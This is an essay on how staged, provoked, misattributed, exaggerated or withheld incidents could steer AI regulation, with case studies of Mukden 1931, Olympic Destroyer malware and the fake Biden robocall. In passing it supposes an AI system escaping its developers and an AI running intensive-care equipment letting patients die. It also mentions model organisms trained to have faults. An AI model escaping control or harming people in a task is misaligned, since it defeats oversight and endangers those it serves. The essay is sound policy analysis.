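# Could staged or manipulated AI incidents capture incident-driven governance?

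## How incidents drive AI policy and how they can be falsified

Incident-driven governance means making or tightening rules in response to striking events rather than to a standing assessment of risk. It is familiar from aviation, nuclear power and pollution control, and much AI policy now takes the same form. An AI system does something alarming, or appears to, and legislators draft a response while the event is still in the news. Their response depends on what people believe happened, and early beliefs are often wrong. Somebody may have staged the event, reported only part of it, or blamed the wrong AI system. The question is whether a false account, deliberate or honest, can determine the resulting rules.

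Something close to this has happened outside AI, when the United States responded to an unstaged plane crash by legislating against the wrong cause. TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours of terrorism spread at once. Within forty-five days, a White House commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorist attack, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month of its report. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) puts the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year. Yet investigators found no evidence of a bomb or a missile. They eventually traced the crash to an explosion of fuel vapour in a nearly empty tank, a kind of failure that aviation engineers already knew about, according to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019).

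### Why incidents move policy

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as three mostly separate streams: the problems competing for officials' attention, the proposals specialists have ready, and the politics of the moment, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials take the public mood to be. When someone joins the three, a policy window opens and change becomes possible. A window can be opened by a worsening statistic or by a focusing event, a sudden and harmful occurrence that pushes an issue onto the political agenda.

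Policy windows matter because policy otherwise tends to stay the same. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the idea of a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that fixes how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Outsiders need a shock to break up this arrangement, and many have their proposals written before the shock arrives. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs and wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

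Governments can therefore adopt a solution well before they have diagnosed the problem. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Birkland observes that the political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security was already operating.

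Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover symbols and officials' personal experiences as well as disasters. Birkland narrowed the term in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. He added "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will have any effect, and many have none. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings seize the attention of Congress but seldom change the law, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own versions of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

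Under this definition, an AI incident needs no victims, because the suggestion of future harm is enough. A forged recording or screenshot that reached officials and the public on the same morning could meet every condition. A false incident also gains some credibility if it comes soon after a real one, because a second event makes the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. In Kingdon's interviews with transport experts, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision in San Diego and, a few months later, a DC-10 crash in Chicago.

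Scholars who use the term also tend to assume that nobody planned the event. Birkland describes a focusing event as outside the control of the main players, who cannot plan one in advance to gain an advantage, as they could with a rally. A staged incident breaks this assumption because it is planned, but it can still have all the effects of a focusing event because it passes for unplanned.

Even when an event is real, people can disagree about what it means. Birkland now argues that a large event becomes a symbol, to which each side attaches the meaning that suits it. He has called his earlier view, that focusing events would clarify the causes of a problem, incomplete at best. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which by all accounts killed no one, supporters of nuclear power presented the accident to Congress as a success, because the plant's redundant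 safety systems had worked.

The economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein describe how public alarm about a danger can reinforce itself, a process they call an availability cascade. A salient event generally sets it off. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each alarmed statement makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more plausible, which makes further statements more likely. People who know little about the danger also adopt what others appear to believe (an informational cascade), and those with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Kuran and Sunstein saw an availability cascade after Flight 800. They write that there were signs the responsible officials did not believe in a terrorist attack, but denial would have sounded callous, so the officials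 pretended in public to take the claims seriously.

Some people start cascades on purpose by fixing attention on chosen incidents and supplying an interpretation. These "availability entrepreneurs" may work in government, the press, companies or charities. One of the article's examples is the scare over Alar, a chemical that American apple growers used. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, produced alarming estimates of the cancer risk to children, and the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast them. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The Environmental Protection Agency later estimated the risk at one-sixtieth of the group's figure, although some scientists still defended the original case when Kuran and Sunstein wrote.

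Entirely invented stories can spread the same way. Journalism students at the University of Tennessee once wrote a press release from a fictitious campaign against "political correctness" and sent it to newspapers. Most ignored it, but many printed the story without checking it, and one added invented details.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that most of these entrepreneurs believe what they say, since they are as prone to the availability heuristic as anyone else, and that their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a real problem the public had neglected. Using a real incident to press for a rule is ordinary politics, but staged or manipulated incidents need watching.

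### The hope for a warning shot

In AI, the debate centres on the "warning shot", an incident that people take as evidence of much greater danger to come. A warning shot could prompt action because the gravest AI risks are abstract, and governments rarely act against a harm that nobody has yet seen. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, states agreed two international conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that favours building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, allows that an emergency such as an AI system escaping from its developers could spur a serious effort to halt, if humanity survives it. The latest supposed warning shot is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It was followed by a House bill to let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House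 AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026) and by questions from senators (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

Some of the people most worried about AI, including campaigners for a pause in its development, distrust this hope. They argue that an event warns only people who already have a picture of the danger and leaves everyone else confused. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment let patients die in several hospitals. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a bad software update, while a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have stopped following the story, and the AI industry would have reason to dispute the finding. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone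 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that warning shots "are unlikely to be clear" and that plenty of warning signs already exist for those who know where to look.

The objection is a good one, but if real incidents are usually muddled, an invented one has an advantage because its maker can choose a single culprit, vivid pictures and an obvious lesson. The confusion around real incidents also gives anyone with a ready explanation a chance to offer it first.

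Even a clear warning might not slow AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence as a game in which each side decides whether to deploy before its rival. In the model, making the possible disaster larger does not materially change that decision. If the players rate their own side above the rival on a key term in the payoffs (π<sub>self</sub> > π<sub>rival</sub>), a warning shot speeds the race up. It slows the race only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs themselves, for instance by imposing liability. This result comes from a stylised game and is not a forecast, but it undercuts the idea that any sufficiently frightening incident, genuine or not, must push policy towards caution, and it suggests that an incident staged to win a pause might speed the race up instead.

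A more modest position than hoping for a warning shot or dismissing the idea is to prepare for one without counting on it. Its supporters want draft policies and relationships with officials in place beforehand, and an explanation ready for the first seventy-two hours, because they think the first plausible account of a crisis tends to stick. Some of them say explicitly that they are not asking anyone to induce a warning shot, and that serious work on the subject should discourage people from manufacturing one. They also admit that preparation could reward people for exaggerating weak signals. There is no reason to doubt their disavowal, but it doesn't constrain anyone else, and their advice about speed is just as useful to someone with a false story.

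Researchers deliberately produce alarming AI behaviour for good reasons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how to set up controlled scenarios that are harmless but still work as convincing warning shots. It gives the example of "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers train to have a particular fault so that they can study it. An open demonstration of this sort doesn't deceive anyone, because the audience knows who arranged it and how, and can judge whether the setup resembles real use. The same demonstration becomes a staged incident if that information is hidden from the audience.

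### Five ways an incident can mislead

The false part of an account can lie in different places, and the place affects what evidence would expose it.

| Way | What took place | What the account gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Someone brought the event about, or faked it, so that others would react | The event passes for genuine |
| Provoked | An AI system did act as described, after someone arranged conditions to draw the act out | The act passes for spontaneous |
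| Misattributed | The event was real | Blame falls on the wrong actor or cause |
| Exaggerated | The event was real and so was the cause | The scale or significance grows in the telling |
| Withheld | The event was real | Someone keeps it, or an important part of it, from the public or the rule-makers |

A false flag combines a staged or real attack with deliberate misattribution, so that someone other than the perpetrator takes the blame. Other combinations are common; for example, a company can report an accident promptly but leave out the worst part. Several of the five can also happen without anyone lying. The misattribution of Flight 800 grew out of rumour and official timidity, and a reporter in a hurry can exaggerate in good faith.

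Provocation is the hardest to judge with AI, because safety testers provoke models as part of their job. A tester who publishes the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts has not misled anyone. But if a headline leaves out those details, readers believe the system acted on its own, even though everything the tester wrote was true.

Withholding an incident leaves a danger looking smaller than it is, whereas the other four usually create alarm or point it at the wrong target. The Soviet government acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Kuran and Sunstein mention in passing that the social process that inflates small risks can also dampen concern about serious ones, and so lead to deaths.

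### What counts as capture

Capture here means a policy response that follows a false account of an incident and would have been different if policymakers had known the truth. Deciding to do nothing because somebody hid the incident or played it down counts as a response. The term is close to an older one, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Regulatory capture usually develops slowly, through shared interests and long acquaintance, and requires no false facts. Capture by incident can happen in weeks, and it may benefit a company, a campaign against that company, a foreign state or nobody. The two can overlap, as when a firm uses a misleading incident to obtain rules that burden its competitors.

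The second half of the definition is harder to apply because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Birkland cites, found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe ended the building of nuclear plants there. A rule that follows an incident was therefore not necessarily caused by it. If a proposal has been waiting for years, a false incident may change only when it passes, and the next true incident might have had the same effect.

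A rule that results from capture may also be worth having. Some of the airport measures of 1996 may have been justified on other grounds, and the hijackers of 2001 did get weapons past the checkpoints. Kuran and Sunstein thought the measures could cause more deaths than they prevented, because making flying more expensive would lead some people to drive instead, which was more dangerous. Even a reader who disagrees with them can accept that a finding that fuel vapour had exploded would have led the commission to address the fuel tanks first.

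### Four questions for every case

The first question is who stood to gain. The answer suggests where to look and whose claims need checking, but it proves little by itself. So many policy entrepreneurs are ready to use an incident that someone benefits from nearly every one, including the genuine ones. Conspiracy theories begin when people assume that whoever benefited from an event must have caused it. The officials who went along with the rumours in 1996 had caused nothing, but they benefited because they avoided looking heartless.

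Attribution means establishing who or what caused an event. With AI, this includes determining whether a person or the AI system chose the act, a problem that air-crash investigators do not face. A confession, physical traces or a transcript (the stored record of a system's inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs) may settle the cause. It matters a great deal who holds that evidence, because the company whose product is under suspicion often holds the transcript, whereas no interested party owns wreckage on the seabed.

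An eighteen-month investigation may be quick for an accident inquiry and still finish after the policy window has closed. Birkland looks for the effects of a focusing event in the two years after it, and the people preparing for AI warning shots think in terms of hours. In April 1999, nearly three years after the Flight 800 crash, Kuran and Sunstein still did not know its cause.

The last question is what policy governments had adopted by the time the truth came out. A false account that fools newspapers for a week but leads to no new rule does a different kind of damage from one that leads to a statute. Outcomes in between include a hearing, a failed bill, or an order that the issuing agency can withdraw. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents can help, but only if someone checks the reports. The terrorism measures of 1996 were at the statute end of this range. They were signed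 and funded while investigators were still working out why the aircraft had exploded.

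## Two proven false flags: the Mukden explosion and the Olympic Destroyer malware

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese army officers set off a small explosion on a railway near Mukden, the Manchurian city now called Shenyang, and blamed Chinese troops. The army attacked about ninety minutes later, and within five months it held every major town in Manchuria. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained a forged clue pointing to North Korea. Unlike the Flight 800 case, both of these involved planned deception.

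### Mukden, 1931

Japan owned the South Manchurian Railway, governed the land along it and kept some 10,000 soldiers, the Kwantung Army, to guard it. Many of the army's officers wanted the rest of Manchuria too. The civilian government in Tokyo preferred what its foreign minister, Baron Shidehara, called a "Friendship Policy" towards China.

Much of the evidence about the plot comes from the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), the Allied court in Tokyo that gave judgment on Japan's wartime leaders in 1948. *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of the judgment, describes two earlier attempts to manufacture a crisis. In 1928 a Kwantung staff officer had Marshal Chang Tso-lin, the ruler of Manchuria, blown up in his train. Others then tried to call out the whole army, but a staff officer who had not grasped the purpose blocked the order. The prime minister wanted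 courts martial, but the army refused, arguing that a trial would expose military secrets. Pressure from the military helped to bring down his cabinet the following year. In March 1931 officers in Tokyo obtained 300 practice bombs to make a demonstration look like a riot and so justify martial law. The war minister stopped them once he understood the plan.

Two real incidents that summer made the staged one easier to believe. In the first, Chinese farmers drove Korean tenants away from an irrigation ditch the tenants were digging. Nobody was hurt, but sensational newspaper reports set off riots in Korea in which mobs massacred Chinese residents. In the second, Chinese soldiers shot a Japanese captain who was on a military mission disguised as an agricultural expert. Japanese newspapers demanded force. But by 18 September, the day the plotters staged the explosion, the Chinese authorities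 had brought the commander responsible for the shooting to Mukden for court martial, and a settlement that would have removed the grievance looked close.

The Japanese army said that a lieutenant and six men on patrol heard the explosion at about ten o'clock, found part of a rail missing and came under fire from the fields. Even by this account, a train then crossed the damaged rail and reached Mukden on time at half past ten. An hour later, Japanese troops attacked the nearby Chinese barracks with artillery while the barracks lights were still on. They reported burying 320 Chinese soldiers and losing two of their own. When a Japanese diplomat urged negotiation, Colonel Itagaki, the senior staff officer there, told him that the Chinese had blown up the railway, and another officer drew a sword.

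The war minister, General Minami, told the cabinet the next morning that the army had acted in "righteous self-defense". The cabinet resolved to stop the fighting from spreading. Two days later, a brigade crossed from Korea without the emperor's approval, which regulations required, and the cabinet agreed to pay for the move. The prime minister recalled that Minami showed him maps with a line the army would not cross, and that the army crossed it almost every day.

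### What the Lytton Commission found

China appealed to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Japan assured the League's Council that its troops were already withdrawing to the railway zone, and the Council adjourned until the middle of October. The Council did not vote to send a commission of inquiry until 10 December. By then the Japanese army had already shown a party of military attachés around. In November a United Press Association telegram from Tokyo reported that the attachés, who had spent one day inspecting places the army had controlled for two months, had unanimously found "nothing more proper" than the Japanese action.

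The British Earl of Lytton led the commission, whose other four members came from the United States, France, Germany and Italy. By the time they reached Tokyo at the end of February 1932, Japanese troops occupied the whole of Manchuria. In March, Manchukuo was founded there as a new state under Japanese control. The commissioners spent six weeks in Manchuria that spring and published their report in October, a little over a year after the explosion.

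The commissioners rejected Japan's main defence. According to *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper summary of the time, they concluded that the Japanese operations "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence". They also concluded that Manchukuo could not have come into existence without Japanese troops and had no general support among the population. They were much more guarded about the explosion itself, setting out the Japanese and Chinese versions without saying who had caused it. They did not rule out that the officers on the spot had believed they were defending themselves, which officers who had planted the explosive could not have believed.

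Diplomacy explains some of this restraint. In private the commissioners had no doubt that Japan was to blame, but the French member, General Claudel, insisted that the report not portray Japan as the aggressor. The commission also took a narrow view of its job. Many commentators had written that it found Japan guilty, but Lytton replied in *Manchuria* (1932) that it had "done nothing of the sort". He compared the commission to a witness giving evidence in court, and said the League still had to hear both sides.

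This approach was sensible because the commission could judge whether the damage justified seizing a territory without establishing who damaged the rail. Its answer would have held even if the Chinese had done it. But the cautious wording also let the officers claim good faith. In February 1933, the League committee that reviewed the dispute again allowed that the officers "might have believed" they were acting in legitimate defence, according to the United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria*.

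The report changed nothing in Manchuria, mainly because it came too late and nobody was prepared to enforce it. Japan recognised Manchukuo in September 1932, before the report came out, and Lytton wrote that the Japanese foreign minister had plainly told the commission it would. Reversing the occupation would have required at least sanctions, but the great powers, in the middle of the Depression, never invoked the article of the League's Covenant that provided for them. Historians also blame the League's preoccupation with disarmament and the lack of support from its members. Miklós Lojkó accepts these explanations as necessary but thinks they are insufficient.

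Japan could reject the findings. Its government complained that the commission had disregarded "unimpeachable sources", such as the information supplied by Japan's own representatives. The League's Assembly adopted the report anyway. Japan's delegation walked out on 24 February 1933 (Wilson, *Containing the Crisis*, 2008), and the following month Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

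### How the plot came to light

Seventeen years after the event and three years after Japan's defeat, the Tokyo tribunal held that the incident was "planned and executed by the Japanese", which the commission had not said. By then, several plotters had admitted their part and explained that they wanted an excuse to occupy Manchuria. The tribunal also had evidence that did not depend on confessions. A company commander at Fushun, an hour and a half away, had warned local people beforehand that an event in Mukden might require his men to leave on 18 September, and he had asked railway officials to arrange a train. The defence said he had guessed the date, but the judges "unhesitatingly" rejected this. The army had secretly installed heavy guns in Mukden eight days before the explosion. On the night itself, Japanese forces went into action almost simultaneously along some 400 miles of railway,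 supposedly in answer to shots at a seven-man patrol.

The victors ran this court, and the defendants had every reason to shift blame. Still, the evidence came from people with opposing interests, including Japanese consular staff who had tried to stop the fighting, and it all fitted the same explanation.

The plotters and the wider expansionist movement gained most, at the expense of China and of Japan's own civilian government. By the time a court established the truth, the policy built on the lie had led to an occupation, a puppet state and a war that Japan had lost. A Library of Congress catalogue summary still repeats the false version, attributing the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists".

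Mukden is an uncertain case of capture because some of the policymakers already suspected the truth. Shidehara had heard before the explosion that the army was planning something, and he complained to Minami, who sent a general to Mukden to stop it. The general let the plotters take him to an inn, where he heard the firing and went to sleep. Even if the cabinet had known everything, it might have been unable to restrain the army. The story of a Chinese attack probably mattered mainly because it gave the army a lawful-sounding justification that was dangerous to contradict, even for ministers who doubted it.

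### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

The malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer struck on 9 February 2018, the day of the Olympic opening ceremony in Pyeongchang. It disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Games, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that it also hit a French technology supplier and two ski-resort hotels. The malware included a wiper, a program that destroys files and backups.

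Within days, researchers and commentators had proposed three culprits. Russia had an obvious motive, because Olympic officials had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag after a state-sponsored doping programme. Intezer, a company that looks for reused code, found links to China. Others suspected Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. On 14 February, the security company Recorded Future advised against choosing among them. Its report *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) concluded that the similarities to other malware had produced many leads but no firm answer, and that the mixture might itself be a false flag meant to confuse investigators.

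The best clue pointing to North Korea was the wiper's Rich header, a hidden list that Microsoft's standard tools add to the Windows programs they build. It records which tools made the program's parts, which versions they were and how many parts each one made. Microsoft never officially documented the list, and few people ever look at it. Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the wiper's list exactly matched the one in an older Lazarus program. The two programs also erased files in a similar way, but the analysts considered that a weak link. The matching lists were more striking because they suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same equipment.

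The analysts then checked the list against the wiper itself and explained the result on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. The list named components of Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a system file that did not exist when that toolkit came out, and its startup routine was one that only the 2010 version produces. The analysts also built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, and its list was completely different. No normal process could have produced both the wiper and its list, so somebody must have copied the list from the Lazarus program.

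They also found another copy of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. The list in this copy was genuine. According to the time recorded in the file, the attackers built it less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, and the analysts thought the attackers had forgotten to forge the list because they were in a hurry. An attacker can also falsify a recorded time, so this detail is weaker evidence than the mismatch in the first copy. Other researchers could check that mismatch themselves because Kaspersky published the files' identifying codes. Independent checking was important because Kaspersky is a Russian company, and it was casting doubt on a North Korean culprit in a case where Russia was also a suspect.

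Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February but held back because it seemed "too good to be true". On 8 March, four weeks after the attack, it reported that the match was forged. Vitaly Kamluk, one of its researchers, told SBS that he was certain of the forgery but did not know who was behind the attack. Kaspersky also reported that the attackers had used an internet privacy service and a hosting provider that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking hacking group, had used before. This was suggestive at most, since both services had other customers. SecurityWeek raised the possibility that Russian hackers were framing Lazarus because Lazarus had earlier tried to frame Russians.

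In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors accused two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. They accused three others of helping with fraudulent messages aimed at Olympic officials, athletes or partners, part of a campaign that began in December 2017. They also linked the unit to other attacks, including NotPetya, which had damaged companies and hospitals around the world in 2017. A malware header could not have identified the individual officers or their tasks.

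In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice describes these acts but does not set out the proof for them or mention the planted clue. It thanks South Korea, Britain's intelligence services, Google, Cisco and others for their help, so investigators could draw on far more than the malware. Kaspersky's tentative lead had pointed to the same country, but researchers usually called the indicted unit Sandworm, and the department does not list Sofacy among the unit's names. The forgery in Olympic Destroyer is proven, but the forger's identity rests on detailed charges that no court has tested.

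If the charges are right, Russia got revenge for its athletes' treatment and a chance that North Korea would be blamed. It took a month to expose the forgery and thirty-two months to charge anyone. No government appears to have punished North Korea in the meantime, so the attempted misattribution did not lead to capture. The attackers still benefited from the confusion, because a government that is unsure whom to punish may punish nobody. Deterrence theorists have modelled this problem formally.

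### Why some clues are worth more than others

A clue is useful to the extent that it would be more likely to appear if one suspect were responsible than if another were. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses this as a multiplication:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (chance of the clue if Lazarus did it ÷ chance of the clue if someone else did it)

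Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten Lazarus attacks would carry the Lazarus header. If only one in a hundred attacks by others would carry it, finding it multiplies the odds that Lazarus was responsible by ninety. But if three in ten of the other plausible attackers would copy it to frame Lazarus, finding it only triples those odds. The results differ because forgery is more likely in the second case, and that likelihood depends largely on how easy and tempting the header is to forge.

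Copying the header was easy because the program runs just as well with a false one. The start-up routine was harder to fake because the program needs it to run. A more patient forger could have built the whole wiper with the old toolkit so that the header and start-up routine matched. Even evidence that is hard to fake can therefore be forged, but each extra layer takes time and skill and gives the forger another chance to make a mistake.

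At Mukden, the easily staged evidence was a short length of broken rail, on a line that the suspects guarded. The guns, the train and the troop movements were much stronger evidence because the plotters needed them to seize the city. Before the first shot, Japan's consul-general had also cabled Tokyo that an officer was predicting a big incident within the week. The Lytton Commission had no power to demand that cable from the Japanese government, whose army was accused.

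Several clues are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. It would be a mistake to multiply the odds once for the header and again for the file-erasing method, because one person with a copy of the Lazarus program could have imitated both. Agreement means more when the evidence comes from sources that no one person controls, such as a victim's server, an email company's records and a foreign intelligence service. In an AI incident, a screenshot, an account name and a post in a chatbot's usual style may all come from one person, so together they prove little more than any one of them would alone.

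## The fake Biden robocall of 2024

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a call in which President Joe Biden seemed to tell them not to vote. The voice was a deepfake, a synthetic recording made to pass for a real person. A month later, political consultant Steve Kramer admitted arranging the calls. He said he had done it to get AI regulated, whereas the plotters at Mukden and the hackers behind Olympic Destroyer had wanted someone else to take the blame. By the time Kramer spoke, a federal agency had already acted.

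### The calls and the trace

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages and call records. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools, and the acquaintance sent back two versions in Biden's voice 76 minutes later. The acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician named Paul Carpenter, received $150. Kramer's script included "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. The message urged people to "save your vote for the November election", which falsely implied that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

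A company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls in about an hour on the Sunday evening. Kramer had first asked for around 25,000, and later told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 people. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reports that he put his total spending at about $500.

Each call was spoofed to display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. New Hampshire was holding its primary in defiance of the national party, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot, so Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Strangers began calling her back that evening, and one woman said President Biden had called her. Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning, and the White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake.

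The public therefore knew almost at once that Biden had not made the call, but it took another month to learn who had made it and what he said his goal was.

By 31 January, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that follows illegal calls back from one phone company to the next, had identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier to handle a number of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, whose client was Kramer. The FCC cites a reply from Life dated 7 February for the link to Kramer. Kramer had assured Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call, but the false number did not hide the calls' source from the companies that had carried them. Like the header in Olympic Destroyer, the number was a label that the attacker could change without affecting how anything worked.

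### The ruling, the confession and the penalties

On 8 February, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC published a ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, the act forbids calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), treats a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking. It took effect immediately.

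The FCC exaggerated when it announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), from the law firm Wiley, explains that such calls remain legal, subject to the same restrictions as calls that use other artificial or recorded voices.

Carpenter told his story to NBC News on 23 February. Kramer confirmed it two days later, as reported in Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024).

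In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It had verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because it judged his conduct deliberate, harmful and egregious. The FCC imposed the fine under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not the new ruling. The Act prohibits misleading caller information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call contains, so Kramer could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. It also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly and follow strict procedures for authenticating caller numbers.

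New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with eleven felony counts of voter suppression and eleven counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, he argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, lacking the national party's approval, was a meaningless straw poll. The jury acquitted him on every count, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

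The League of Women Voters and three voters sued him in a separate civil case, and he never appeared in court. In November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, the robocall law and two state laws. The judge awarded each voter $7,500 and barred him from similar conduct nationwide. Two weeks later he was refusing to pay the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). Neither case settled why he did it, because juries do not give reasons and the civil judge had no defence to weigh.

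### Whether to believe Kramer

Kramer told Ramer that he had watched campaigns prepare to misuse AI while regulators did little, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to deal with the problem himself. He chose the Sunday before the primary because even people uninterested in politics would be paying some attention. He testified that he had thought, "This is going to be my one good deed this year," according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*. If his account is true, he was an availability entrepreneur who staged his own incident.

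Kramer may instead have arranged the calls to help Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the nomination and stood to gain if fewer people wrote in Biden's name. Kramer had been working for Phillips, whose campaign paid him more than $250,000 around the time of the calls, according to an NBC News report quoted by the blog JoeMyGod (2024). Kramer said the contract was for getting Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and that the campaign knew nothing about the calls. Phillips said he would have fired Kramer for suggesting them. The FCC obtained Kramer's correspondence and the record of the payment to Carpenter, and did not accuse the campaign in its order of any part in the scheme.

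The best evidence for Kramer's account is his choice of Sullivan's number. He told investigators that he picked her partly for her media contacts and expected her to make a fuss. Someone who only wanted to keep Biden's supporters at home would have had little reason to alert the person best placed to warn them. But her name also made the call more convincing, which is how the FCC interpreted the choice. Kramer also gave his explanation only after Carpenter had exposed him.

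Kramer's behaviour afterwards is harder to reconcile with a public warning. On the Monday morning he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". Carpenter said Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer apparently got some of what he wanted when the FCC issued its ruling, but he still kept quiet. He says he meant to come forward after the South Carolina primary in late February, but Carpenter went public just before it, so nobody can check whether he would have. A dated statement left with a lawyer before the calls would have settled the matter, but the FCC's account of the evidence mentions none.

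Sullivan did not believe him. He phoned her months later to explain himself, and she testified that she saw the call as an attempt to pass off voter suppression as a good deed.

Publicity was probably part of Kramer's plan, because the date and phone number he chose both helped attract it. The evidence that he wanted publicity in order to prompt regulation is mostly his own word. He may also have had several motives. He told investigators that using an AI voice of a well-known politician produces a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls, so he had noticed the technology's commercial value as well as its dangers. A good motive would not contradict the FCC's finding that he intended to deceive, because his demonstration depended on voters believing the message.

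### Did the call capture the ruling?

The timing suggests that the calls influenced the FCC's ruling. The commissioners voted on 2 February, twelve days after the calls. In her statement on Kramer's fine, the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, described the ruling as the first thing the agency did about New Hampshire and said "We acted fast". Commissioner Geoffrey Starks had used the call as his leading example when he voted for the ruling, writing that such cases were "no longer theoretical".

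But the FCC had been working on the question since the previous autumn. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), a notice of inquiry released on 16 November, the FCC said that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing ban on artificial voices. It also asked the public whether AI calls might "disrupt elections" or imitate public officials. Earlier in 2023, a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence".

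Five days before Kramer's calls, 26 state attorneys general (2024) asked the FCC to treat every AI-generated human voice as artificial. They worried that businesses might claim that a sufficiently conversational AI was equivalent to a live agent and so needed no consent. The comment period closed the same day, and no commenter opposed the reading the FCC later adopted. The body of the ruling cites the New Hampshire call only in a footnote, next to a news story about scammers who imitate relatives. The outcome did not surprise lawyers writing on JD Supra.

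The calls therefore probably affected when the FCC ruled and how much attention the ruling received. Rosenworcel announced her proposal only after the calls, a week before the ruling (Cooley, *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA*, 2024). Without the calls, the agency might have taken months longer. It had a proposal nearly ready when the policy window opened, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

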